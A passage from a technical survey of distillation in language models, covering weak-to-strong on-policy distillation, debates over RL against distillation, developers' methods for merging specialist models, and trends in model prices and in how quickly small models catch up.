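| Standard | ln(0.30/0.60) = −0.69 | Discourages it |
| Change due to RL | ln(0.30/0.10) = +1.10 | Encourages it |

The standard method pulls the student's confidence down towards the teacher's, even where the student is already better. The variant passes on only the direction in which RL moved the teacher. It scored higher in nine of the ten weak-to-strong pairs, and raised the score of the 14B student paired with the 0.5B teacher from 77.7% to 79.9%.

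Letting the student write its own answers is also essential here. When Bao and colleagues first trained the 14B student on text from the 0.5B teacher, its score fell by 32 points, to about the teacher's level. Even after on-policy distillation, the student ended 19.4 points lower than it did without that first stage. In one of the experiments described earlier, the same preparation had helped when the teacher was stronger than the student.

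Even with purely on-policy training, a student can learn too much from a weak teacher. Early in each run, the student's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from its starting version, which measures how far training had moved it. Later, some students levelled off and others got worse, most clearly those with the smallest teacher. Where scores fell, the student's average reward from the teacher kept rising, so the student was becoming more like the teacher while solving fewer problems. This is consistent with the theories under which training should stop early. Each student-teacher pair had only one run, and all the experiments used one model family and mathematics answers of at most about 2,000 tokens, so the formula's exact numbers may not hold in other settings.

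### Comparing these students with direct RL

Beating a small teacher is easy for a large student, so a stricter test is whether the student also beats the same model trained directly with RL. The table shows results for the students of the 0.5B teacher, which scored 39.8%. The starting scores are the final scores minus the reported gains, and the last two values for direct RL are approximate.

| Student | Start | After distillation | Direct RL | Share of RL's gain |
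|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.8 | 53.0 | 63.6 | 57% |
| 3B | 53.2 | 61.4 | 73.6 | 40% |
| 7B | 61.0 | 72.7 | 81 | 58% |
| 14B | 72.6 | 77.7 | 87 | 35% |

Three of the four students already outperformed the teacher before distillation. The 14B student started 33 points ahead of the teacher and gained only 5 points from distillation. None of the four matched the results of direct reinforcement learning.

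Other pairs give better evidence that a student can overtake its teacher. In one, the 7B student started at about 60%, below the 3B teacher's 73.6%, and finished at 80.3%. It gained nearly as much as it would have from direct RL, even though its teacher was less than half its size. Part of this gain came from the RL reward, through the teacher, and the rest came from the student's own earlier training.

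RL on a small model takes less compute than RL on a large one, so a developer could train one small teacher and use it for a family of models. However, the large student still has to generate answers and update its parameters, so using a small teacher doesn't reduce the compute per token. By the operation counts used earlier, each token takes about 141 billion operations for a 14B student with a 0.5B teacher, and 140 billion for RL on the same student. Any saving must again come from needing fewer tokens, but the published comparison covers scores rather than total compute.

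### Chains of teachers

If a small teacher can improve a larger student, that student might make a better teacher for the next size up. Bao and colleagues tested this. They trained only the 0.5B model with RL, then distilled it into the 1.5B model, distilled that model into the 3B, and so on up to 14B. They also tried chains that skipped sizes.

| Final student | Best score through a chain | Direct from the 0.5B teacher |
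|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| 7B | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| 14B | 76.8 | 77.7 |

Every chain did slightly worse than direct transfer, even though the later teachers had much higher scores. The differences are about one point and come from single runs, but the three chains that used the RL-change variant also did worse at every step. In earlier work on weak-to-strong training, however, passing through intermediate model sizes helped on chess puzzles.

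A comparison with AlphaGo Zero suggests why the chains failed. In each round, AlphaGo Zero's network learned from new search and new game results. In these chains, only the 0.5B model was rewarded for right answers, and each later step could lose part of what that model had learned without adding anything new. A chain with fresh RL at every size would be closer to Ord's proposal but would cost more.

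### Self-distillation and ensembles in pretraining

A teacher can also help a student of its own size learn more from a fixed amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* because pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of real text but set no limit on compute.

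In one experiment, the best model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57 after ordinary training. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of eight models of this size trained from different random starting points, reached 3.32. Running the ensemble takes eight times as much compute as running one model.

To avoid that expense, the researchers had the ensemble generate text and trained a new 300M model on a mixture of this and the real text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's advantage. It did worse than the ensemble but better than the best single model of its size. It also beat 3.43, the lowest loss that Kim and colleagues estimated a single model of any size could reach by ordinary training on the same text.

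In a self-distillation experiment, a 300M model served as the teacher for a new model of the same size, which was trained on the same kind of mixture of real and generated text. The student roughly matched that 3.43 and clearly beat its teacher. Keeping the real text in the mixture was crucial, since models trained only on generated text often get worse.

Neither student saw any real text that its teacher had not seen, but each made better use of the same data. One theory holds that a network tends to pick up only some of the useful patterns in its data, and that its random starting point determines which ones. In this theory, a student can learn both its teacher's patterns and those it finds itself, so self-distillation works like a small ensemble. This again takes extra computation, because the developer runs training several times to produce one better model.

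### Weak teachers in pretraining

Lu and Liu, whose results on the capacity gap appeared earlier, also trained their 1.7B student with weaker teachers. The table shows the percentage change in the student's performance with each of three teachers, compared with ordinary training on the same text. Positive numbers are improvements. "Familiar text" is the kind of text the models trained on.

| Teacher | Familiar text (perplexity) | Other text (perplexity) | Benchmark accuracy |
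|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30 billion tokens | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| 0.7B, 50 billion tokens | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 1.7B, 50 billion tokens | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

The last teacher differed from the student only in its random seed. The two smaller teachers were clearly worse than the student would have been without a teacher, yet the student's benchmark accuracy still rose a little. A relative gain of 1.3% is only about half a percentage point at these scores, and such averages are noisy.

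These results depend on how much weight training gives to the teacher. With 20% of the weight on the second teacher's predictions and 80% on the real next token, the student's perplexity on familiar text was nearly unchanged. With all the weight on the teacher, it was 21.8% worse. The student therefore learns mostly from the real text, and the teacher's predictions add information about which other tokens would also have made sense.

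Larger students benefit less on familiar text. An 8B student trained with the 0.7B teacher did 3.2% worse on familiar text than one trained without a teacher, though it did 1.4% better on other text. This matters for frontier developers because their new model is often larger than any teacher they have.

The comparison also gives the distilled student more compute. By the 2N and 6N rules, scoring every token with a teacher of the student's own size adds a third to training compute. A developer could use that compute to train the student on a third more text instead. In Lu and Liu's data, increasing a 1.7B model's training text from 50 to 80 billion tokens lowered its perplexity on familiar text from 12.2 to 11.5. An extra third would therefore lower it by roughly 3% to 4%, compared with 1% from the equal-sized teacher. By the same estimate, more text also comes out ahead on the other two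 measures, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Weak teachers therefore seem useful in pretraining mainly when good text is scarce.

### Whether training adds new abilities

The Qwen3 experiment gave only weak evidence that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve while RL just makes it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined this question more thoroughly with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

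pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If RL only makes rare successes more common, it should raise pass@1 a lot but barely change pass@256.

That is roughly what happened when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
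| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score, but the model then solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before. Other models and five other RL algorithms gave similar results. On AIME 2024, a 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before RL. A version trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23.

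Lucky guesses could account for some of these successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. For five of six problems, the model without RL had produced at least one valid argument. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

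By contrast, DeepSeek's 7B student of R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning from the teacher, whereas current RL mostly makes better use of what the model already has. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because the student had learned from a much larger model and from far more material than the RL runs used.

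These results also bear on Ord's proposal, because making 256 attempts and keeping a correct one is a form of amplification, and RL teaches the model to produce such answers at the first try. After one round, the model solved only 28% of problems at the first try, while its starting version could solve 69% in 256 attempts, so there was still plenty of room for improvement. But the next round could go further only if the new model also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the starting version did, and it solved fewer. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, kept improving because a better network also made its search better.

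Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of options. Go has relatively few possible moves at each turn, so AlphaGo Zero could start by playing at random. Language allows so many possible texts that RL has to start from a pretrained model, which rarely writes anything far from what it has learned. When it does, the result is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so RL keeps the model close to its starting point.

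*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) disputes parts of this account. It agrees that distillation can help a model solve more problems, but attributes this to new knowledge rather than new patterns of reasoning. To separate the two, the researchers trained a student only on the teacher's answers to questions the student could already solve, and compared it with DeepSeek's student, which had probably also learned new facts and techniques. This explanation does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiment in which a student improved at AIME after training on one calculus problem, because that experiment did not establish that the student could solve problems it previously could not.

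The other replies defend RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the developer chooses training problems to suit what that model can already solve. It also cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve, and that RL looks better when tests cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more RL would change their result. They tested text models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so their findings don't establish a limit on what RL can do for frontier models now.

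They also suggest combining distillation with RL, because a distilled student gives RL a better starting point. One of the models they tested, DeepCoder-14B, was built this way by applying RL to DeepSeek's 14B student. As with the other models, RL improved its first attempts at programming problems, but the distilled student caught up when both had many tries.

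## What developers report about distillation in their own models

Most student models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, while flagship models can have over a trillion. Developers' technical reports give some idea of what happens at that scale. Some developers say they used distillation, and some describe a training recipe that implies it. For other models, outsiders can only guess whether it was used.

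### Large teachers and small products

According to Hugging Face, Google's report on Gemma 3, a family of small open models, says that their final training relies on distillation from a large teacher model. The Gemma 4 report describes a similar recipe, which implies that Google used distillation there too. Google has also said that it distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model, from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

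Meta announced in April 2025 that it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, from Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion. Behemoth was still in training, so its training forward passes could also supply soft labels for Maverick, avoiding most of the extra compute needed to produce them.

| Student | Teacher | Distillation is |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | A large instruction-tuned model | Stated |
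| Gemma 4 | Not named | Implied |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unknown | Supposed |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | Stated |
| Small Qwen3 models | Qwen3 models with 32 and 235 billion parameters | Stated |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini | Unknown | Supposed |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku models | Unknown | Supposed |

The suppositions are plausible because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have large models that could serve as teachers. But a small model is not necessarily distilled from the largest one in its family. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate pretraining on 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (13 billion active parameters) and does not name the larger V4-Pro (49 billion) as its teacher.

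Before post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining), Flash scored 68.3 on MMLU-Pro. The older DeepSeek-V3.2, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 65.5 at the same stage. DeepSeek credits better data, architecture and training methods. A model being cheap and capable is not evidence that it had a large teacher, though these scores don't rule out distillation in the colloquial sense, because pretraining data can contain text from other models.

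### How DeepSeek merges specialists

In flagship models, the teachers are usually specialists that the developer trained for this purpose. DeepSeek built V4 in four steps:

1. Pretrain a general model.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following.
3. Train each copy further with RL, using rewards suited to its domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.
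4. Distill more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The specialist for each kind of task scores the student's answers.

The loss in the last step is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences,

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i),

where wᵢ is the importance of each specialist. This step replaced a stage in which DeepSeek had trained earlier models by RL on several domains at once. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* explains that such mixed RL became expensive and that its domains conflicted, so progress in one eventually hurt another.

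DeepSeek compares the student's and specialist's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the chosen token made training noisy and often unstable. The vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, storing them all for a 10,000-token answer would take over 2 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the specialist's last internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities as needed during training.

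In its account of this stage, DeepSeek gives no compute figures and no scores from before the merger. V4 also has a new architecture, optimizer and training set, so readers can't tell from its final scores how much the merger contributed.

Other developers use the same approach. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models that do. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 had nine in-house teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort.

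### Scores before and after merging

Xiaomi and NVIDIA published more detailed results. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) covers a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers an NVIDIA model with 550 billion, 55 billion of them active. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software bugs, Terminal-Bench on command-line tasks, BrowseComp on facts that are hard to find on the web, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) on expert-level questions in many fields. The last column shows how much of the gap to the specialist the student closed.

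| Model | Test | Before | Specialist | After | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal-Bench | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
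| | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| | HLE | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

In Xiaomi's full results, the student beat a separate specialist teacher on five of seven tests, by at most 1.8 points. Such small leads mean little, because scores moved by between −3.9 and +4.1 points on five other tests where the best teacher was the student's own starting version. Xiaomi also adds ordinary RL rewards to the distillation signal by default, which may explain some of the leads.

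Nemotron has a larger lead on Terminal-Bench. NVIDIA found that the student did much better than its teacher on data science tasks. It suggests that the student benefited from a different teacher, trained on office work, but did not test this explanation. If so, merging can produce a model that is better at a task than any of its teachers.

The result on HLE is the weakest. NVIDIA had made the reasoning specialist by fine-tuning the student on about 40 billion tokens, mostly solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and then applying RL. The specialist was therefore itself a student of another company's model. It scored 92.5 on a set of olympiad problems, above the 89.8 that DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro at maximum effort. This fits the earlier argument about selected answers, because NVIDIA had kept mathematics solutions only if a judge model marked them as correct, though RL contributed too.

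On-policy distillation passed on little of what this specialist had learned. NVIDIA's explanation is that the final student had not been trained on DeepSeek's solutions and rarely generated anything like them, so the specialist had little useful text to score. A synthetic experiment in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Four models went from near zero to over 95% accuracy on a new procedure, but none got beyond about 30% when the answers depended on facts available only to the teacher. A student that can't tell the right answer from other candidates will seldom generate it, so the teacher can seldom reward it.

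NVIDIA also tested a brief warm-up, in which the student first trained on a little of the specialists' own training data.

| Test | Before | Distillation alone | Warm-up and distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Without the warm-up, most of the gains on GDPval and BrowseComp disappear. NVIDIA does not report scores after the warm-up alone, so some of these gains may come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than on-policy distillation.

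### Repeating the merger

NVIDIA went through this process twice. After the first merger, it trained new specialists from the merged model, then distilled both new and earlier specialists back into that model. The first round raised the average score on the 11 tests NVIDIA lists by 8.1 points, and the second raised it by 1.2.

This resembles the cycle Ord proposed, with fresh RL in each round. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested a second round in a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The merged model had 94% of the first specialists' gains after one round and 99% after two. The second round's specialists reached 103%, so RL could still improve the model, but only slightly. In both cases, the second round improved the model much less than the first, but two rounds are too few to show where the process levels off.

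### Why the teachers are no larger than the student

A developer's largest model has no larger in-house model to learn from, so it learns from specialist models instead. These are normally copies of the student with extra reinforcement learning, and Hugging Face observes that they are good teachers because of their specialization rather than their size.

A larger teacher can even make a student worse. Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, raised their 30-billion-parameter student's average on two AIME exams from 50.0% to 58.4% by training it with a mathematics specialist of the same size. When they replaced the specialist with a stronger 235-billion-parameter model, the average instead fell from 50.0% to 48.6%. The student wrote less like the larger teacher, so the reverse KL between them started at about 0.19 instead of 0.04. When the student learned from the larger teacher's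 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the average fell below 1%.

This agrees with the experiments in which on-policy distillation worked best when student and teacher reasoned alike. Much larger teachers can still work, as they did for the small Qwen3 models, but those students had first trained on their teachers' text. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes another case, in which specialist models of 4 billion parameters taught a single document-reading model of 0.8 billion, so the same process merged the specialists and shrank them.

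Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's token distribution to use. DeepSeek uses the whole vocabulary, while matching several likely tokens worked best for OvisOCR3. NVIDIA found that scoring only the chosen token did better on some agent tasks, and Ma and colleagues also got slightly better results that way. The best choice probably depends on the student's size and how different it is from the teacher.

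### Merging by distillation and by other methods

Ma and colleagues also ran the most useful controlled comparison. Starting from the same 30-billion-parameter model, they trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then tried several ways of combining all three abilities in one model. The first column of numbers shows the share of the specialists' gains that each method achieved, averaged over the three fields.

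| Method | Share of gains | Mathematics | Instructions | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 |
| RL on one field after another | 78% | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 |
| Mixed RL on all fields | 88% | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 94% | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 |
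| Separate specialists | 100% | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 |

Distillation did best overall, but it beat mixed RL by only 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software. The scores in the last two fields come from a single test run, so the ranking could partly be luck.

Distillation needed slightly more samples than mixed RL when the specialists' training is included. The merged model reached the specialists' level in instruction following and software after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in each field, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000. But training the specialists had already taken about 150,000 to 175,000 per field. Liu and colleagues did find that merging specialists saved total compute, so the result seems to depend on the setup.

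The clearer advantage is organizational, because separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own methods. If one run fails, only that team has to start again. This could shorten the time between models even if it saves no compute. DeepSeek also says its system for merging specialists speeds up new releases, but gives no figures for the time saved.

Mixing domains in RL does not always cause conflicts between them. The Chinese developer of GLM-5 trained the model by RL on mathematics, science, code and tool use together, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports stable and significant gains in all four.

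### Repairing lost abilities

GLM-5's developer had a different problem. It trained the model in successive stages of RL, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and finally on general quality, and each stage could weaken what the model had learned before. The last step of training was therefore a repair:

1. Keep the model as it was at the end of the earlier stages.
2. Give the final model questions from those stages.
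3. Have the earlier version that was trained on each kind of question score the answers.
4. Update the final model to match those scores.

The teachers here are earlier versions of the student. This kind of repair takes little compute per question because the model makes only one attempt at each, whereas the preceding RL needed 32 attempts to compare. Each training step covers 1,024 attempts. The report gives no measure of how much ability the model had lost or recovered. According to *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 also uses distillation between stages. Thinking Machines Lab likewise fine-tuned a model on new material, then used the version from before the fine-tuning as its teacher.

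Distillation can also cause the kind of damage it is used to repair. While training Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters released in October 2026, NVIDIA saw some test scores peak within a few steps and then decline. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes precautions that included splitting the merger into two stages, with the abilities that improved fastest mainly in the first. For tasks without a specialist, NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, which discouraged the student from changing.

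In the second stage, NVIDIA also softened the teachers by mixing 20% of the teacher's probability with 80% of the student's own. In the earlier example about the price of pens, the student gave the wrong multiplication sign a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.05, for a reward of −2.48. With the softened teacher, the reward would be ln(0.49/0.60) = −0.20. No token's reward can fall below ln 0.8 = −0.22, so a few strong disagreements can't dominate training.

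The two stages took 30 and 40 steps on 128 nodes of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Based on the published batch sizes, the student generated about 56,000 answers in total, which is a small number for a model of this size and about as many as RL in Nemotron 3 Ultra used in seven steps. NVIDIA does not report how many hours this took, and the figures exclude training the specialists.

### Learning from a hint

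A model can also be its own teacher if the copy acting as teacher gets extra information. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used this method to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor started from the open weights of Kimi 2.5, pretrained the model further on code, and trained it with reinforcement learning.

A reward at the end of a long programming task gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point where the model could have done better. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the model has tried to use a tool incorrectly and the hint lists the available tools. With the hint, the model gives a higher probability to a valid tool. Cursor then trains the model to produce probabilities closer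 to these without the hint, so that it learns to avoid the mistake on its own.

The hint makes the teacher better than the student by adding information from outside the model, so the model isn't improving from its own text alone. Cursor combined the hints with ordinary RL and other changes, so Composer's scores don't show how much the hints contributed. In the agent experiments described earlier, adding self-distillation to RL lowered scores, so a benefit can't be assumed.

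NVIDIA uses another form of self-teaching to make serving faster and cheaper without replacing the main model with a smaller one. Nemotron 3.5 Super has a small attachment that predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. NVIDIA trained this attachment to match the main model's probabilities. With random sampling, the average number of tokens accepted per check rose from 3.79 to 4.61, or 22%. The extra training also changed the attachment's inputs, so distillation may not account for the whole gain.

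### What the reports leave out

To isolate distillation's contribution, a developer would have to train the same flagship model twice with equal total compute, once with a merger and once without. None of these reports describes such an experiment. Xiaomi's and NVIDIA's scores before and after merging show that the merger transferred abilities, but not whether mixed RL with the same compute would have done as well. Ma and colleagues come closest to this experiment, with a model a tenth the size of MiMo-V2-Flash.

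The wide adoption of merging is indirect evidence that it helps, since these developers compete with one another and could have kept using mixed RL. But they may be copying each other's published recipes, and the benefit could be faster development rather than better models.

Most of the evidence comes from developers that release their models' weights. One of them, DeepSeek, estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. Distillation is therefore an established part of building models near the frontier, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclose too little about their training to show how much the most capable models depend on it.

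## Market data: prices and the time small models take to catch up

Developers report little about distillation in the most capable closed models, but those models' prices and test scores are public. These data show how quickly the price of a given level of ability drops. Other things also lower prices, so distillation's share of the drop is hard to work out.

### The falling price of a given score

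The most detailed estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. The token counts came from the research group Epoch AI. The prices, which covered April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices.

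They then fitted this equation:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ · t

Here, s is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. β₁ reflects how much more a better score costs, and β₂ reflects how the price of the same score changes over time. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67 = 5.3 each year.

The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The AIME questions come from a mock version of the competition.

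| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The SWE-bench data, with only 13 points, are consistent with no fall, since a factor below 1 would mean a price rise. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on the price per token, was a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting tokens, using a later period and including far more models.

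To estimate how much of the fall was technical, they looked at open-weight models separately. Anyone can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided by the yearly fall in hardware costs. Their figures imply the following breakdown, in which the three factors multiply to give the total:

| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |
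| Competition (all models compared with open ones) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues call the remainder algorithmic progress, and define it broadly enough to include distillation, better training data and mixtures of experts. If the breakdown is right, distillation accounts for at most a threefold fall per year, and probably much less.

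The threefold figure is uncertain, with confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 8 on the mock AIME. When all open models are included, not just the best-value ones, the remainder drops to 1.9 on the mock AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, the latter of which would be a slight price rise. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a separate finding that models became 3.1 times as energy-efficient on the same hardware. But that gain was spread over 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8 times a year.

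### The rising price of the best score

Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This range is also rough, because the regressions for record-setting models include only five to seven data points per test.

Both trends can hold because they follow different things. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, distinguishes the spending needed to reach a fixed score from the score a model reaches when spending is high. Suppose the price of any given score falls fivefold each year, while the price of the best score triples:

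| Score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2024 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Best of 2025 | not available | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| Best of 2026 | not available | not available | $9.00 |

Once a model has reached a given score, the price of achieving that score falls, but the price of always using the best model triples each year. This happens when a small improvement takes much more computation. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold but the next gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best model costs ten times as much to run.

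Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much progress there would be if users' spending stayed constant. On GPQA Diamond, a model that scores 50% would be followed a year later by one that scores about 79% if the price could rise, but only 66% if the price stayed the same. On the mock AIME, the corresponding scores are 93% and 90%. Higher spending therefore accounts for about half the progress on the science questions but little of the progress in mathematics. They suggest that RL may have improved models' mathematics and programming without directly raising running costs.

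### Whether high running costs last

Toby Ord argues that RL creates a lasting economic burden because it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many users, but somebody has to pay for each long answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes Ord's argument and replies to it.

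Ord also argues that adding RL compute brings poor returns. In a chart OpenAI published for o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer AIME questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, RL would need about 10,000 times (100²) as much compute to match the first gain. Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because the chart has few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. It also cites a study in which a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO as compute increased.

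Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are expensive to run at first but doubts that they stay expensive. It cites distillation from reasoning traces as a prominent reason, along with better serving software, better chips and models that learn to reason more briefly. It roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

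In its main worked example, however, the whole saving came from shorter answers rather than a cheaper student. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Because token use fell nearly ninefold but total cost fell only threefold, GPT-5.2 must have cost about three times as much per token.

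Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. A company that needs last year's level of ability will soon get it cheaply, but a developer that needs the best model available, for research or as a teacher for smaller models, pays a high price again with each new generation.

### How long small models take to catch up

Another measure of how capability spreads is the time small models take to match the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Its example of such a card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

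In its data, for example, LG AI Research's 32-billion-parameter model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75. On LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released in July 2025 had a rating of 1,382, compared with 1,367 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Distillation has produced the top-scoring small open model on a major benchmark at least once. When DeepSeek released its 32B student of R1 in January 2025, the model's score of 62 on GPQA Diamond was the highest in Epoch AI's data for small open models. This matched the score of OpenAI's o1-mini at high effort, released just over four months earlier. Within about six weeks, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, beat DeepSeek's student by 48 to 41 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which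 combines results from many tests, but did not beat it on GPQA Diamond.

Epoch AI has since published newer estimates for open models of any size, but its ten most recent *Data Insights*, up to December 3, 2026, do not include an update for models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. This gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026.

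*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) gives a newer score for a small model and compares it with others tested by August 2026. The Qwen model scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point less than two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 27 gigabytes, so it fits in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes with a little room for the KV cache. If the two larger models were about four months behind the frontier, like the best open models earlier in the year, the Qwen model was at least that far behind. Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months may therefore still hold, though the lower end looks more likely than the upper.

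Not every small model does this well. In the same month, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It scored 35, while Meta's flagship scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

### Muse Ember and Muse Wonder

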